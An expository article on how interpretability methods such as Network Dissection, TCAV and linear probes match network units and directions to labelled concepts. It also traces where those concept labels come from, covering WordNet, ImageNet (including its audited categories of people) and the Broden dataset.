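# WordNet and ImageNet Categories as the Concept Vocabulary of Neural Network Interpretability

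## How units and directions are matched to labelled concepts

Interpretability research studies what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. One family of methods compares parts of the network with concepts that people have already named, such as "dog", "wheel" or "striped", to find which parts match which names. Many of the names come from WordNet, an English lexical database that groups words of the same meaning into entries (synsets), or from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted under WordNet's nouns. Some parts of a network match none of the names. Researchers disagree about what that means, and their disagreement depends on details of how the matching works.

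### Units, activations and directions

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and each number in the new list is the activation of one unit. In a convolutional network, the usual design for image recognition in the 2010s, a unit is a whole channel. It applies the same small filter at every position of the image and produces a grid of activations, called an activation map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter. Researchers can record these activations for any input. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit that activates most strongly on table lamps, in a network whose training labels named only types of place.

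A direction is a weighted combination of units, measured as a single quantity. If two units have activations *a* and *b*, then 0.8*a* + 0.6*b* is a direction, and so is *a* alone, with weights of 1 and 0. The activations of a layer with 256 units can be pictured as a point in a space of 256 dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space, and its value for an input is how far along the arrow the point lies. The linear representation hypothesis is that a language model encodes high-level concepts as such arrows. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) describe this hypothesis as the starting point of an earlier account, by Park and colleagues, of how language models represent general and specific concepts. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without using labels. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite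 a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

The methods in this section need a concept inventory (a fixed list of labelled categories) and a probe dataset (labelled inputs to run through the trained network). In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe the task as translating between two spaces, one of the network's activations and the other of an unknown set of human concepts. They warn that the translation may leave some of the network unexplained and will never cover every human concept.

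### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues needed images in which people had already marked where each concept appears, so they assembled Broden, a dataset with 1,197 labelled concepts ranging from colours to whole scenes, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. They then measured how well each unit's activation map, used as a rough mask, picks out the pixels of each concept.

The procedure begins with a run of every Broden image through the trained network. The researcher records the unit's activation map for each image, and no further training takes place. Each unit *k* then gets a threshold of its own, $T_k$, at the level that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of all locations in all images:

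$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Activation maps are much coarser than photographs. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the map has only 13 by 13 cells. The researcher therefore enlarges the map to the resolution of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills in smooth values between neighbouring cells, and binarises it. Every pixel at or above $T_k$ counts as on and every other pixel as off. For an image *x* this gives a mask $M_k(x)$, and the annotators' labels give another mask, $L_c(x)$, for the pixels that show concept *c*. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks, the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

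$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over the whole dataset, so a single image with a perfect overlap has little effect on a unit's score. They exclude images with no labels of the concept's type, so an image without texture labels, for example, cannot lower a unit's score for "striped".

Suppose a unit is on at 50,000 pixels in the images that count, annotators marked 80,000 pixels as "lamp", and 20,000 pixels are in both groups. The union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 20,000 = 110,000 pixels, so the IoU is 20,000 / 110,000, or about 0.18. Annotators also marked 150,000 pixels as "table", and the unit is on at 10,000 of them, so the IoU for "table" is about 0.05. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, so this unit qualifies for both concepts. They keep only the top-ranked label, so they report the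 unit as a lamp detector.

Real matches do not score very far above the 0.04 threshold. On the project page for *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues show the best units for several concepts in networks that classify places. In ResNet, the best unit for "train" scores 0.293 and the best for "house" scores 0.142. In VGG, one of the two best "train" units scores 0.058. Scores are low partly because a difference in size between a unit's active region and the concept limits the IoU. If a unit is on at 0.5% of pixels and a concept covers 20% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.005 / 0.20 = 0.025, even when every active pixel lies inside the concept. The 0.04 threshold is a convention, and Bau and colleagues report that other values change the number of detectors in every network but leave the ranking of the networks stable.

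To score a whole layer, they count its unique detectors, the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects. Twenty units that all detect dogs add one to the count. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) argue in a longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, that this measure better captures the diversity and coverage of the concepts in a network. ResNet has the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but VGG leads when the count is divided by the number of units in the layer.

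Bau and colleagues also used the count to test whether single units match Broden's concepts more often than random directions do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. This replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them but loses no information, since a later layer can undo it. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%.

To check the labels, the team showed paid raters the image patches that activate a unit most and asked whether a given phrase described them. For the units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret (194 of 256), raters accepted 91% of descriptions that other people had written and 71% of the labels from Network Dissection. In the first layer the figures were 82% and 37%. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure for Network Dissection there to Broden, whose colour and texture concepts matched only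 a minority of these units well. People could therefore describe many of these units in words that Broden lacked. The results cover image classifiers from 2012 to 2016, and Bau and others added tests of how units affect a network's behaviour to the method in 2020.

### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

Random directions match few concepts, but a researcher can also search for a direction that fits a particular concept. Kim and colleagues do this with concept activation vectors and let the user choose the concept.

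To find a concept activation vector, the user gathers example pictures of a concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random pictures as counterexamples. The user runs both sets through the trained network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

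A direction that separates striped pictures from random ones may still play no part in the network's decisions. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, measures whether it does. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of layer *l* on picture *x*, $h_{l,k}$ for the function that turns those activations into the network's raw score for class *k*, and $v_C$ for the vector of concept *C*, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is a directional derivative:

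$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The directional derivative is the rate at which the "zebra" score changes as the activations move a tiny step in the striped direction. A positive value means that the step raises the "zebra" score. The TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class with a positive derivative, regardless of its size. If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive derivative, the TCAV score is 0.8.

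Any set of images, even unrelated ones, will yield a vector and a score, so Kim and colleagues use a significance test to filter out meaningless results. They train the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures, and run a two-sided t-test on the scores. If they cannot reject the hypothesis that the true score is 0.5, they drop the concept for that class and layer. For example, they dropped "dotted" for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet despite its high score. Wherever "striped" and the concepts compared with it passed the test, "striped" ranked as the most important.

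TCAV's developers also tested it on a task where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on pictures of cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, some of them wrong, then measured each network's accuracy on images without captions. The TCAV scores for the picture and the caption closely matched which of the two the network relied on, as measured by this test.

TCAV has no fixed list of concepts in principle, because a user can supply pictures of anything. For a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, Kim and colleagues used the signs that doctors look for, such as microaneurysms. For two standard image classifiers, they took concepts from Broden, ImageNet, a collection of labelled faces and an image search engine. For the class "dumbbell", 30 search results per concept were enough to show that the network relied on the arms holding the weight.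 With a search engine, users don't need an existing dataset, but they still have to type a word for the concept.

Later users mostly went back to labelled datasets. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that the choice of probe dataset was "almost entirely dictated by which datasets have concept labels", and that Broden was the most common. To measure how much the choice matters, they ran Network Dissection on 123 units of a ResNet trained to classify places, first with ADE20k and then with Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden. The two datasets gave 60 of the units very different labels. One unit was labelled a "pool-table" detector with ADE20k (IoU 0.069) and a "horse" detector with Pascal (IoU 0.171).

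Concept activation vectors also varied between datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained vectors for the same 32 concepts on ADE20k and on Pascal and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was below 0.09. The vectors separated their concepts well within each dataset, so poor training does not explain the low similarity. The researchers suspect the cause is a difference in what the datasets contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The direction found for a concept therefore depends heavily on the images used to train it, not just on the concept's name.

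### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's internal activations. The classifier behind a concept activation vector is also a probe, but the main result of a probing study is the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training. Most probing studies examine language models.

In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) tested whether the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model, distinguish the "Apple" of "Apple stock rises" from the "Apple" of "Apple juice is healthy". They trained one yes-or-no probe for each of 34 broad classes, such as "organization" and "food", and reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of almost 85%. They took their labels from a resource based on Wikipedia. They also considered WordNet's word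 senses but noted that other researchers had criticised them as too fine-grained.

Other studies take their labels from WordNet. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) drew 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations: synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (more general terms, as "animal" is to "dog") and hyponyms (more specific terms). They added 1,000 unrelated pairs, placed every pair in neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B", and trained linear probes to classify the relation. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. At the best layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the probes correctly classified 98% of antonyms, 84% of hyponyms, 75% of hypernyms and 74% of synonyms. With Pythia-70M, a model about a hundredth of the size, accuracy ranged from 68% for antonyms to 49% for synonyms.

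Diera and Scherp then reversed the order of the words and swapped the labels to match. A probe that had learned the direction of the relation should do equally well, but on Llama, accuracy fell from 89% to 65% for hyponyms and from 88% to 81% for hypernyms. A good score on WordNet labels can therefore depend partly on something other than the relation WordNet records. They also list WordNet as a limitation because its English-centred structure may not apply to other languages.

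Nava and Wyart used WordNet without a probe, taking its hypernym graph as their working definition of semantic hierarchy and testing whether word vectors line up with it. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the main axes of variation among the vectors follow the tree from the top down. For a tree of organisms, one early axis separates plants from animals, and later axes separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same pattern in word2vec, a far simpler method that relies only on which words occur near each other in text. Words close together in WordNet's graph tend to occur together more often, and they prove that, under mild conditions, this is enough to produce the pattern. A match between a model's directions and WordNet's hierarchy therefore need not mean that the model has a special mechanism for categories. The test also could not detect other groupings,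 because it included only words with a noun entry in WordNet.

Another problem with probe accuracy is that the probe itself can learn the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For comparison, they built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

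| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes score nearly the same on the real task, but the large probe does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Accuracy can also understate what a layer has learned. With a probe of this larger kind, ELMo's second layer scored 97.0%, slightly below the 97.1% of a baseline with random, untrained weights, but its selectivity was 8.8 against the baseline's 1.6. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the untrained network rely on word identity, while probes on ELMo's second layer must use something that ELMo learned.

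WordNet labels raise the same concern because they attach to words. A probe that recognises "beagle" could store the answer "dog" in its own weights, whether or not the model groups beagles with other dogs. Diera and Scherp reduce this risk by keeping the words in their training pairs out of their test pairs.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise behind control tasks that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should learn them equally well from any representation. The paper's own method, which gives the task to the language model as a prompt, reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. Judged by this gap, known as selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper point the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead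 measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule.

Neither has replaced the original idea. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to probes on steps in a model's written reasoning. Such a probe might learn only a step's position in the chain, so one of the controls shuffles the real labels among steps at the same position. All 50 main probes beat that control.

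### When nothing matches

Network Dissection scores every unit against all 1,197 concepts, so each unit has a best match. If that match scores 0.04 or less, the unit stays unlabelled and is not included in the count of unique detectors. The method does not describe what an unlabelled unit responds to. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit may match a concept people understand and still score poorly because Broden lacks that concept.

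The equivalent in TCAV is a statistically insignificant concept, which Kim and colleagues mark with an asterisk in their charts instead of giving a score. The result applies only to one concept, one class and one layer, and the same concept may pass the test at the next layer. A probe fails when its accuracy is low, or when its accuracy is high but the control accuracy is equally high. Low accuracy may mean that the model does not represent the category or that the probe is too simple to detect it. For links between words in a sentence, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy and their largest reached 93.9%, and they infer that the simplest probe cannot extract some information about syntax.

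Network Dissection starts from the units, so any units it fails to match to a concept can be listed and inspected. TCAV and probing start from the concepts, so when they fail, they leave a concept without a direction. They also do not find directions that correspond to no concept on the list.

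## Where the categories in the labelled datasets come from

A unit can be labelled a detector only for a concept on the dataset's list. The researchers who built ImageNet and Broden took most of their category names from older lists. The makers of those lists had other aims, such as making dictionaries easier to search or finding out how English speakers group their words for texture. The list makers' choices still affect which units can get a label and how specific the label can be.

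### WordNet

WordNet began in 1985 as an aid to searching dictionaries. Alphabetical order puts "tree" near "treason" and far from "oak", so a group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University, led by the psychologist George Miller, wanted a way to find words by meaning. The plan soon grew, as Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) explain in *Introduction to WordNet*. Psychologists had many theories about how people store words in memory but often tested them on only fifty or a hundred examples. The Princeton group wanted to see which theories held for the whole common vocabulary of English, so they organised their database according to those theories. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, then presented it as a resource for computer programs, and none of these aims required its words to name things that can be photographed.

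A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets. "Board" appears in both {board, plank} and {board, committee}. Two words can share a synset if one can replace the other in some context without changing whether a sentence is true. "Plank" can usually replace "board" in a sentence about carpentry, but not in one about a company's directors. Miller and colleagues assume that readers know English and already have the concept, so the synonyms only need to show which concept is meant, not explain it. Where English has no suitable synonym, the lexicographers add a short gloss, as they do for "board" meaning regular meals that a person pays for.

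WordNet's design starts from words. Miller and colleagues picture the vocabulary as a table with a column for each word form and a row for each meaning that the words can express. Meanings with no English word get no row, except for a few for which the group invented phrases to help with categorisation. They aimed for roughly the coverage of a good college dictionary and did not try to include proper names. By 1993 the database had about 57,000 nouns and noun phrases in 48,800 synsets.

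WordNet arranges these noun synsets in a hierarchy by linking them to more general synsets, called hypernyms. It links *x* to *y* if native speakers of English accept the sentence "An *x* is a kind of *y*". They accept that an oak is a kind of tree and that a tree is a kind of plant, so "oak" goes under "tree" and "tree" under "plant". Most nouns have a single hypernym, so the hierarchy is shaped like a tree, rarely with more than a dozen levels.

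Some of those levels come from biology textbooks and others from ordinary speech. The levels above "bronco" are mustang, pony, horse, equine, odd-toed ungulate, placental mammal, mammal, vertebrate, chordate, animal, organism and entity. Miller and colleagues suggest shortening such chains by leaving out every word with fewer than two senses in an ordinary dictionary, because rare and technical words tend to have few senses. This leaves pony, horse, animal, organism and entity, which they consider much closer to what a layperson would expect. "Tree", by contrast, is an everyday word that botanists have little use for, because it covers plants from very different groups, and the same plant can grow into a tree in one climate and a bush in another.

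The lexicographers also had to make decisions that tests of usage could not settle. Most people who hear "cat" think of a pet, but WordNet has "cat" as the general term above both "house cat" and "big cat" because the group tried to avoid entries in which a word is a kind of itself.

The tree depends on a theory of memory that psychologists already disputed. In 1969 the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian reported that people confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly", and are slowest to confirm "a canary has skin". They inferred that people store singing with canaries, flying with birds and skin with animals, and need time to move from one level to the next. Later experiments fitted this account less well. For example, people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is, although the theory gives both the same link to "bird". By the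 time Miller and colleagues wrote, most psychologists of language agreed that English speakers organise common nouns hierarchically, but many had given up the idea that each noun inherits its properties from the level above. Miller and colleagues kept that idea, arguing that response times might reflect how people use words rather than what the words mean.

WordNet's tree is therefore a model of one vocabulary, and its makers knew of evidence against some of its assumptions. Diera and Scherp count a probe's answer as correct if it agrees with WordNet, and Nava and Wyart use the hypernym graph to define hierarchy, so their results measure agreement with that model.

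Lexicographers wrote WordNet's entries by hand in source files, which a program then compiled into the database. They divided the nouns among 25 topics, including animals, food, man-made objects and people, and consulted two published thesauruses. In 1988, Miller, Fellbaum and two colleagues credited eight lexicographers and programmers besides themselves. Miller and Fellbaum (2007) listed eleven contributors in *WordNet then and now*. The two papers name 20 people in total, though neither claims to give a complete list. The sponsors included the US National Science Foundation and several military research agencies.

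A large team of Princeton students later matched each noun, verb and adjective in a collection of texts to a WordNet sense. Miller had expected this to be straightforward, but the team learned that a fixed list of separate senses is not a particularly good model of the vocabulary in a speaker's head.

People looking at a picture often don't use WordNet's word for what it shows. Ordonez, Liu and colleagues, in *Predicting Entry-Level Categories*, compared categories from the bottom of WordNet's tree with the names people give the same things. People called both a Weimaraner and a Gordon setter "dog", and both an eastern kingbird and a cactus wren "bird". Psychologists call the name that comes naturally an object's entry-level category, which is not always at the same height in the tree. People call an American robin a bird because it is a typical one, but they call a king penguin a penguin.

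To find these names automatically, Ordonez and colleagues first tried climbing the tree from the specialist word. Their method scores each hypernym by how common it is in text from the web, subtracts a penalty for its distance from the starting word and picks the highest score. If *v* is the starting category, the method chooses the word *w*, from among *v* and its hypernyms, that maximises

$$\phi(w) - \lambda\,\psi(w, v)$$

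Here $\phi(w)$ is the logarithm of the word's frequency, $\psi(w, v)$ is the distance between $w$ and $v$ in the tree, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. With a good $\lambda$, "grampus griseus" becomes "dolphin" rather than "animal".

No setting can produce a name that is not above the starting word in WordNet's tree. For example, people tend to call a rhea an ostrich because the two birds look alike, but "ostrich" is not a hypernym of "rhea". The tree also omits some links that most English speakers would accept. Ordonez and colleagues point out that WordNet does not list "kitten" as a kind of "cat" or "tulip" as a kind of "flower". A unit that responds to both kittens and adult cats would match an everyday category, but the synsets under WordNet's "cat" would cover only part of that category.

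### ImageNet

WordNet has no pictures. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), also at Princeton, built *ImageNet* to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. The first version covered 12 branches of the tree, including mammals, vehicles, furniture and fruit, with 5,247 synsets and 3.2 million images.

The ImageNet team began by sending the words of each synset to several image search engines. To get more results, they sometimes added a word from the level above if it also appeared in the synset's gloss. WordNet's gloss for "whippet" describes a small, slender dog of greyhound type, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They then translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian using WordNets in those languages. Translation brought in more varied photographs but no new categories, since every search started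 from a synset in the English WordNet. After the team removed duplicates, a synset had more than 10,000 candidate images on average. Only about one in ten search results matched the synset.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a set of candidate images with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. They often disagreed about more specialised categories, such as Burmese cats. Deng and colleagues therefore had at least ten workers vote on a first sample of images for every synset, and used the results to estimate how likely an image was to be correct given its votes. An image with two votes in favour and none against had an estimated 97% chance of being correct for "cat", but only 83% for "Burmese cat". Workers kept voting on each remaining image until the estimate passed a threshold. A separate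 group of people checked 80 synsets at each depth of the tree and found that 99.7% of the images were correct on average.

That figure measures how well the images fit the definitions. The procedure did not test the categories themselves, because workers could reject a photograph but could not rename a category, split it or suggest another. Still, about 20% of synsets ended up with very few images, either because the web had few pictures of the thing, as with "vespertilian bat", or because the thing is hard to show in a picture, as with "two-year-old horse". For some synsets, no image won a majority of votes.

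ImageNet also inherited WordNet's uneven level of detail. Its mammal branch had 1,170 synsets and its bird branch 872, compared with 197 for furniture and 164 for musical instruments. Deng and colleagues noted that, to their knowledge, no other image dataset had 147 categories of dog. They compared ImageNet with labels from the ESP game, in which two players type words for the same picture and try to match each other. Players mostly chose words from the middle of the hierarchy, such as "bird", and rarely "sparrow" or "vertebrate". A far larger share of ImageNet's images have specific labels. Deng and colleagues considered this an advantage over the game, and it is one for training a system to tell breeds apart, but it also makes ImageNet's labels more specific than the words people volunteer.

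Most of the image classifiers in interpretability research were trained on a subset of 1,000 classes that the ImageNet team chose for an annual competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015) describe the selection in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. No class could be a hypernym of another, so the list could not include both "dog" and "beagle". For the 2012 competition, the organisers replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds to test whether systems could make fine distinctions. Well over 100 of the 1,000 classes are now dog breeds, so "dog" itself is not a class.

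A network that has to distinguish more than 100 dog breeds would benefit from units that respond to the differences between them. Whether those units get useful labels depends on the categories in the labelled dataset. The Pascal datasets, which supply part of Broden, have a single class for dogs. If one unit responds to terriers and another to spaniels, the best label either can get from that class is "dog".

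### ImageNet's categories of people

One of WordNet's 25 topics is people, and the ImageNet team later collected photographs for the nouns in that topic too. English has many nouns that insult or judge people. It makes sense for a dictionary to record them, but the team's procedure turned them into labels for photographs of real people.

The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew wide attention to ImageNet's labels for people in their essay *Excavating AI* (2019). They found racist and sexist slurs among the categories, along with words such as "failure", "hypocrite" and "kleptomaniac", which describe a person's character or history rather than their appearance. A picture of a young man drinking beer was labelled "alcoholic". Paglen's web application ImageNet Roulette let visitors upload a portrait and see which category a trained network assigned to it.

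Members of the ImageNet team published their own audit, *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2020), in which annotators reviewed all 2,832 synsets for people. The annotators marked 1,593 as unsafe, either because the word is offensive in itself or because applying it to someone could offend in some contexts. The team decided to remove these synsets and their 600,040 images, which left 1,239 synsets with 577,244 images.

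Yang and colleagues then measured how well a picture can convey each of the remaining 1,239 categories by asking crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily a word brings an image to mind. Only 158 categories scored 4 or higher, so fewer than 6% of the original categories were both inoffensive and easy to picture by this standard. The causes they name include WordNet's unchanging vocabulary and the attempt to illustrate all of its categories with images.

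This is the best-documented case of a dataset taking over unsuitable words from a dictionary, but the same percentage does not apply to the rest of ImageNet. In the first 12 branches, which covered animals, plants, physical objects and landforms, about 20% of synsets had very few images. The problem also barely affected the classifiers that researchers usually analyse, because only three of the 1,000 competition classes are kinds of person (scuba diver, groom and baseball player).

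### Broden

Bau and colleagues built Broden from five existing datasets: ADE (also called ADE20K), Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. A program added the colour labels. Bau and colleagues give these figures for each type of concept:

| Type | Where the labels come from | Number of classes | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | ADE and Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 |
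| Scenes | ADE | 468 | 38 |
| Parts | ADE and Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 |
| Textures | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
| Materials | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colours | A program | 11 | 59,250 |

The class counts add up to 1,376, but Zhou and colleagues give a total of 1,197 for the same table. The counts therefore give only the approximate share of each type in the inventory.

#### Scenes

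The scene names come from WordNet by way of the SUN database. Xiao, Hays and colleagues (2010), in *SUN Database*, went through about 70,000 WordNet terms and picked out those that name a place or an environment, checking whether each word could complete a phrase such as "I am in a place". They merged synonyms and separated some scenes that look different in photographs, such as the inside and the outside of a church, which left 899 categories. The categories in Places, the collection on which many of the networks in *Network Dissection* were trained to recognise scenes, come from SUN. ADE's photographs come from SUN, Places and an older collection, LabelMe.

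As a result, the scene labels in Broden come from the same list as the labels used to train a network on Places. If a unit in such a network matches "kitchen", the match is still a real finding about the unit, but it is weaker evidence that networks arrive at human categories on their own than a match with an object, which the training labels did not name.

#### Objects and parts

Most of the object labels depend on one person's work. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2017) explain in *Scene Parsing through ADE20K Dataset* that a single expert annotator, Adela Barriuso, outlined and named the objects and their parts. She typed the name she thought right instead of choosing from a fixed list, and added names as she came across new things. The team preferred one annotator to a crowd because different people give the same object different names. The final list had 3,169 labels.

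Barriuso had already spent years on similar work, labelling tens of thousands of images for SUN. In *Notes on image annotation* (2012), she and Antonio Torralba, one of the researchers behind Broden, describe the difficulties she met and the decisions she made to keep her labels consistent. Many scenes that seem clear at a glance contain regions that are hard to name when an annotator has to outline each one.

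Even a careful annotator does not always label the same image the same way. When Barriuso relabelled a sample of ADE images after several months, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The differences include where she drew outlines, which objects she labelled, and what she named them. Because Network Dissection compares units with these masks pixel by pixel, some of the mismatch between units and concepts comes from the annotations.

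One annotator chose the names for the objects in ADE, and the team later matched those names to WordNet synsets. Many of the published labels list the synonyms in a synset. The label for cars, for example, is "car, auto, automobile, machine, motorcar", exactly as in WordNet.

Pascal began as a competition in recognising 20 classes of object, such as "dog", "bicycle" and "sofa", which the organisers chose themselves. Two extensions, Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part, added labels that were not selected from WordNet. *The Role of Context for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation in the Wild* (Mottaghi, Chen and colleagues, 2014) introduced Pascal-Context, which labels whole scenes. A small group of annotators started with a list of 80 labels and could add others for regions that did not fit. Pascal-Part divides the original classes into parts such as heads, legs and wheels.

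#### Materials, textures and colours

The other three types do not come from WordNet either. The materials are from *OpenSurfaces* (2013), by Bell, Upchurch and colleagues. Crowd workers outlined surfaces in photographs, mostly of rooms, and picked a name for each material from a list the researchers had prepared. Wood, tile and fabric are common in such pictures, so the list covers the materials of furnished interiors best.

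The texture words come from a psychology experiment in *The Texture Lexicon* (Bhushan, Rao and Lohse, 1997), in which people sorted 98 English words for visual texture into groups of similar meaning. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2014), in *Describing Textures in the Wild*, based the Describable Textures Dataset on this list. They dropped some words, merged near-synonyms and kept 47, including "striped", "chequered" and "cobwebbed", then searched the web for pictures to match each one. As in ImageNet, the words were chosen before the images, so a texture that English speakers can recognise but have no adjective for could not become a category.

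Broden has only 11 colour labels, and a program labelled each pixel with one of them, using the model from *Learning Color Names for Real-World Applications* by van de Weijer, Schmid and colleagues (2009). They took the 11 basic colour terms of English from a 1969 study by the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay. They then trained the model on images that a search engine returned for each term, so that it could predict the term from a pixel's colour. Other languages divide colours differently. Broden has no separate label for light blue, so a unit that responds only to that shade would have to match "blue" as a whole.

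Colours and textures together have 58 labels, a tenth of the number for objects. They matter most in a network's first layers, where Bau and colleagues attributed Network Dissection's poor labels to a shortage of such concepts. That shortage goes back to decisions made in a sorting experiment and a study of colour terms, long before researchers applied the resulting categories to neural networks.

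#### How Bau and colleagues merged the lists

The source datasets overlap and use different names, so Bau and colleagues required every class in Broden to correspond to an English word. They merged labels that shared a synonym, so cats from different datasets belong to a single class, "cat".

Merging categories by synonym can combine unrelated ones when a synonym is too general. WordNet's synset for "car" includes "machine", for example, so merging on that word could put cars and washing machines in one class. Bau and colleagues therefore listed 29 over-general synonyms, including "machine" for "car", and ignored them when merging.

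Broden also drops words for position, such as "left" and "top". Pascal-Part has a label for the left front leg of a cat. In Broden, a black pixel inside that region counts as "cat", "leg" and "black", but nothing records that the leg is on the left or at the front. Suppose a unit responds only to the front legs of animals. Its best match among the parts is "leg", but the mask for "leg" also includes hind legs, which lowers the unit's score. The unit could therefore stay unlabelled, even though annotators had marked the front legs separately and English has an ordinary phrase for them.

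Finally, Bau and colleagues removed every label with fewer than 10 images. This probably explains much of the drop from ADE's 3,169 labels to Broden's 818 object and part classes, which also include classes from Pascal. An object that the annotator recognised and named could therefore be missing from Broden because it appeared in too few images.

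## The view that agreement with human categories is what interpretability measures

Bau and colleagues knew that Broden left out many concepts. They still used it to measure interpretability because they define interpretability as how closely a network's units match concepts that people understand. By this definition, a unit can be essential to a network's decisions and still not be interpretable.

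### The case for a fixed list

An explanation has to use terms its audience already knows. Bau and colleagues asked whether networks learn "disentangled" representations, in which each unit stands for a separate factor such as "wheel" or "green". They argue that what counts as disentangled depends on what people perceive as mixed up. A unit that responds to both cats and cars looks mixed up only to someone who thinks of cats and cars as different things. If a human standard is unavoidable, a published list of concepts lets everyone see what the standard is.

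A fixed list also makes scores comparable, both between networks and within one network as it is trained, because the concepts, images and formula stay the same. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained to recognise ImageNet's objects and trained it further to recognise places. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept the same concept. One unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows. If people had described the units in their own words before and after, it would have been hard to tell a change in the unit from a change in the wording.

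A score can also contradict a researcher's impression. Researchers usually interpreted a unit by looking at the few images that activated it most. Zhou and colleagues show a random mixture of units that looks like a very consistent head detector when judged by its top images. Its IoU over the whole dataset is less impressive, because missed heads and responses to other things lower the score.

### The rotation experiment

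In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If that were true in general, there would be little point in labelling single units. It would also suggest that almost any direction could match a concept in an inventory as broad as Broden.

Bau and colleagues tested this claim by randomly rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which removed 80% of its unique detectors. They also tried partial rotations, and larger ones removed more detectors. A later layer can undo the rotation, so the rotated layer still supports classification as well as before. Zhou and colleagues checked that a network can learn to use the rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that classified places with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper layers. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and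 51.7% with the rotated ones.

So two networks can behave identically but get very different interpretability scores. This is good evidence that the score measures something real about the units, because a concept list loose enough to match anything would have matched the rotated directions too.

But the result depends on the network's design. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, link it to the ReLU, a function that sets negative activations to zero, one unit at a time. They prove that a change to the activations before a ReLU can be reproduced by an equivalent change after it only if it reorders the units, multiplies each by a positive number, or both. A general rotation does not meet this condition, so a ReLU gives the directions of single units a special status.

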